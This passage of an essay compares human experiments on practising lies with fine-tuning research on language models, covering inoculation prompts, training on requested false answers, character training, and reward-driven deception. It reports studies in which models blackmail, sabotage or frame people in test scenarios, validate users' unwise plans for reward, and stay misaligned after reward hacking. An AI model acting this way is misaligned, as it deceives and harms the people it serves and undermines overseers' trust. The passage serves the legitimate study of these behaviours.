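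Later work has begun to look at how these cues work. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts revive the behaviour more strongly when they produce internal activity closer to that produced by the training instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested instructions built around an invented word. Even a statement that the word did not apply often revived the bad behaviour, which suggests that models respond more to the word than to the meaning of the sentence.

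Wichers and colleagues note other limits: developers must know in advance which behaviour they want to avoid, longer training sometimes weakens the effect, and some inoculated models became more likely to comply with harmful requests. In the Anthropic study, researchers also added the permission to completed attempts and trained on the edited text. This did not prevent misalignment, especially in tasks where the model acts on its own.

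### Training on requested lies

One experiment by Dubiński and colleagues is similar to the instructed lies of the psychology laboratory. They instructed a model to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and to treat everything else truthfully and helpfully. The model replied, for instance, that the Korean War began in 1776. They then trained models on 6,000 such replies with the instruction attached, so the models had a cue to lie, like the yellow letters shown to volunteers in lie-test experiments.

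They then asked the usual open-ended questions. These were not trivia, so a model following the instruction should have answered them normally. Without the instruction, the models showed little or no misalignment. With it, they gave these percentages of misaligned answers:

| Model | Trained on its own false answers | Trained on another model's false answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.6 | 21.6 |
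| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.1 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.1 | 16.1 |

The last two models had a longer instruction, which described the wrong answers as a kind of game. Before training, the model had produced no misaligned answers. Training models to lie on request therefore affected more than the requested lies, but mainly while the request was in force. In two cases out of three, training a model on its own false answers did less damage than training it on another model's, perhaps because it already gave its own answers a higher probability. In another version, DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on false answers written by a model that reasoned before replying. Including that reasoning, which could include a statement that the user wanted a wrong answer, lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 6.3% to 3.1%.

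These percentages measure harmful and hostile answers, not honesty. The researchers did not report whether the models became more likely to lie to someone who wanted the truth. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on requested lies, persuasive essays, debate speeches or villains' dialogue and then measured its honesty outside those tasks, though one may exist because the field moves quickly.

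Researchers could run such an experiment fairly easily by training three copies of a model on essays about higher tuition fees. The first copy would learn from examples in which users ask for a persuasive essay in favour of higher fees. The second would learn from the same essays, given as answers to users who ask for the model's own view. The third would learn from balanced essays of similar length. In new conversations, the researchers could measure belief by asking each copy what it thinks of fees, and then measure honesty by giving it the MASK scenarios on unrelated subjects. If an explicit request protects models, as it seems to when they are trained on insecure code, the first copy should score about as well as the third.

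### How far training in good character carries over

If training on falsehoods can make a model behave worse in general, training on good behaviour might have the opposite effect. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4 and other Claude models, using invented situations in which an AI could gain by blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. At first, Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of cases.

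They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to do wrong in situations like those in the test. This lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which an assistant gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked at least as well, lowering the rate to about 1%. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour than the models trained on situations like those in the test.

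Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on fictional stories that showed AI characters behaving well and described what went on in their minds. Training on these stories and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although few of the stories involved blackmail. This is the nearest thing to a test of acting, and it suggests that a character in a story can influence how a model behaves as itself, for better and presumably also for worse. But the stories were about AIs, so they describe the model more closely than a role usually describes the actor playing it.

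They also found the reverse of inoculation. Training on examples of very good behaviour improved the model more when an instruction to be ruthless came before the examples. Good behaviour is surprising after such an instruction, so on the explanation above, the training has to change the model's general character more.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it behave worse in closely related settings, but the effect tended to disappear after later reasoning training. Training on documents about well-behaved AI made no substantial difference in realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that their improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. The two teams used different documents and models, so the results do not strictly conflict.

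Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But training against deception has generalised in at least one study. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised ways to train deception out of a model. The best method also reduced problems in longer test conversations and worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Both good and bad training can evidently have broad effects, but developers cannot yet count on them.

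### Role frames, practice and escalation

Actors and debaters say their honesty is protected when people know they are playing a role. A request for insecure code seems partly similar, because it also gives a reason for the words that comes from outside the speaker. Students whom an experimenter told to slant their descriptions of Michael later remembered him without the slant, and models that wrote flawed code for a teacher stayed well behaved on most questions. The mechanisms may differ, though, because the students could tell themselves why they had chosen their words, while in training the request simply makes the reply more predictable.

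A frame can also bring a behaviour back. In one study, bankers reported more winning coin tosses after answering questions about their work, though larger samples at other banks showed no clear effect. The evidence that such cues work is much stronger for models, and some of the cues make little sense to a human reader. An instruction not to behave in a certain way can trigger that behaviour in a model, whereas a person would presumably understand the instruction.

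In people, the effects of practising lying did not carry over reliably to new questions, whereas training on insecure code changed models' answers to questions about nearly anything. This may be partly because volunteers keep telling the truth in the rest of their lives. Dubiński and colleagues found that a little ordinary material has a large effect on models too. GPT-4o trained on 10% helpful conversations and 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but it still did so 25% of the time when the instructions asked for answers in a coding format.

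The advisers who overstated the value of the pennies told bigger lies over time when they gained from them, possibly because lying came to feel less unpleasant. Language models have no established counterpart to this escalation, and nothing in them is known to correspond to the fading discomfort. However, reward in training can act like the advisers' gain, since it strengthens whatever earns a high score. Hu and colleagues had a model act as a therapist for simulated users, then trained it on the conversations those users had rated highest. Some users were "biased" and wanted approval for unwise plans, such as starting to drink again.

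| Share of biased users | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers on DeceptionBench after training | 27.9% | 30.5% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 36.5% |

The overall rise is modest, with a dip at 20%, and with about 180 test cases, chance could just about explain even the difference between the two ends. The results also come from separate models trained with different users, so they don't show one model lying more over time. What happens after the reward stops may matter more. Sellers in the card game lied much less as soon as lying paid less, but reward hacking in the Anthropic study left models misaligned even in tests where they had no score to earn. Safety training on ordinary chat then removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted on its own.

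### Why neither case predicts the other

A person can resist an instruction to lie, as a few of the students in the dull-task experiment did. Training adjusts a model's weights to make the false reply more likely, whatever the model would have said itself. It usually repeats this thousands of times, often with text that someone else wrote, whereas the volunteers in most experiments told a few dozen lies of their own. Training on a model's own replies is closer to what the volunteers did, and it often causes less harm.

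Training that seems to have little to do with wrongdoing can also change a model's broader behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to express unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became more likely to give misaligned answers elsewhere. They suspect that the model associates odd preferences with bad intent. Few people would expect a volunteer to become hostile after praising bad recorder playing, so a broad change in a model need not mean that the same exercise would corrupt a person.

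The reverse inference is just as doubtful. A volunteer who lies on request remembers afterwards that it was only an experiment. A fine-tuned model keeps the changed weights but not the training conversations, so it may have no record that anyone asked it to lie.
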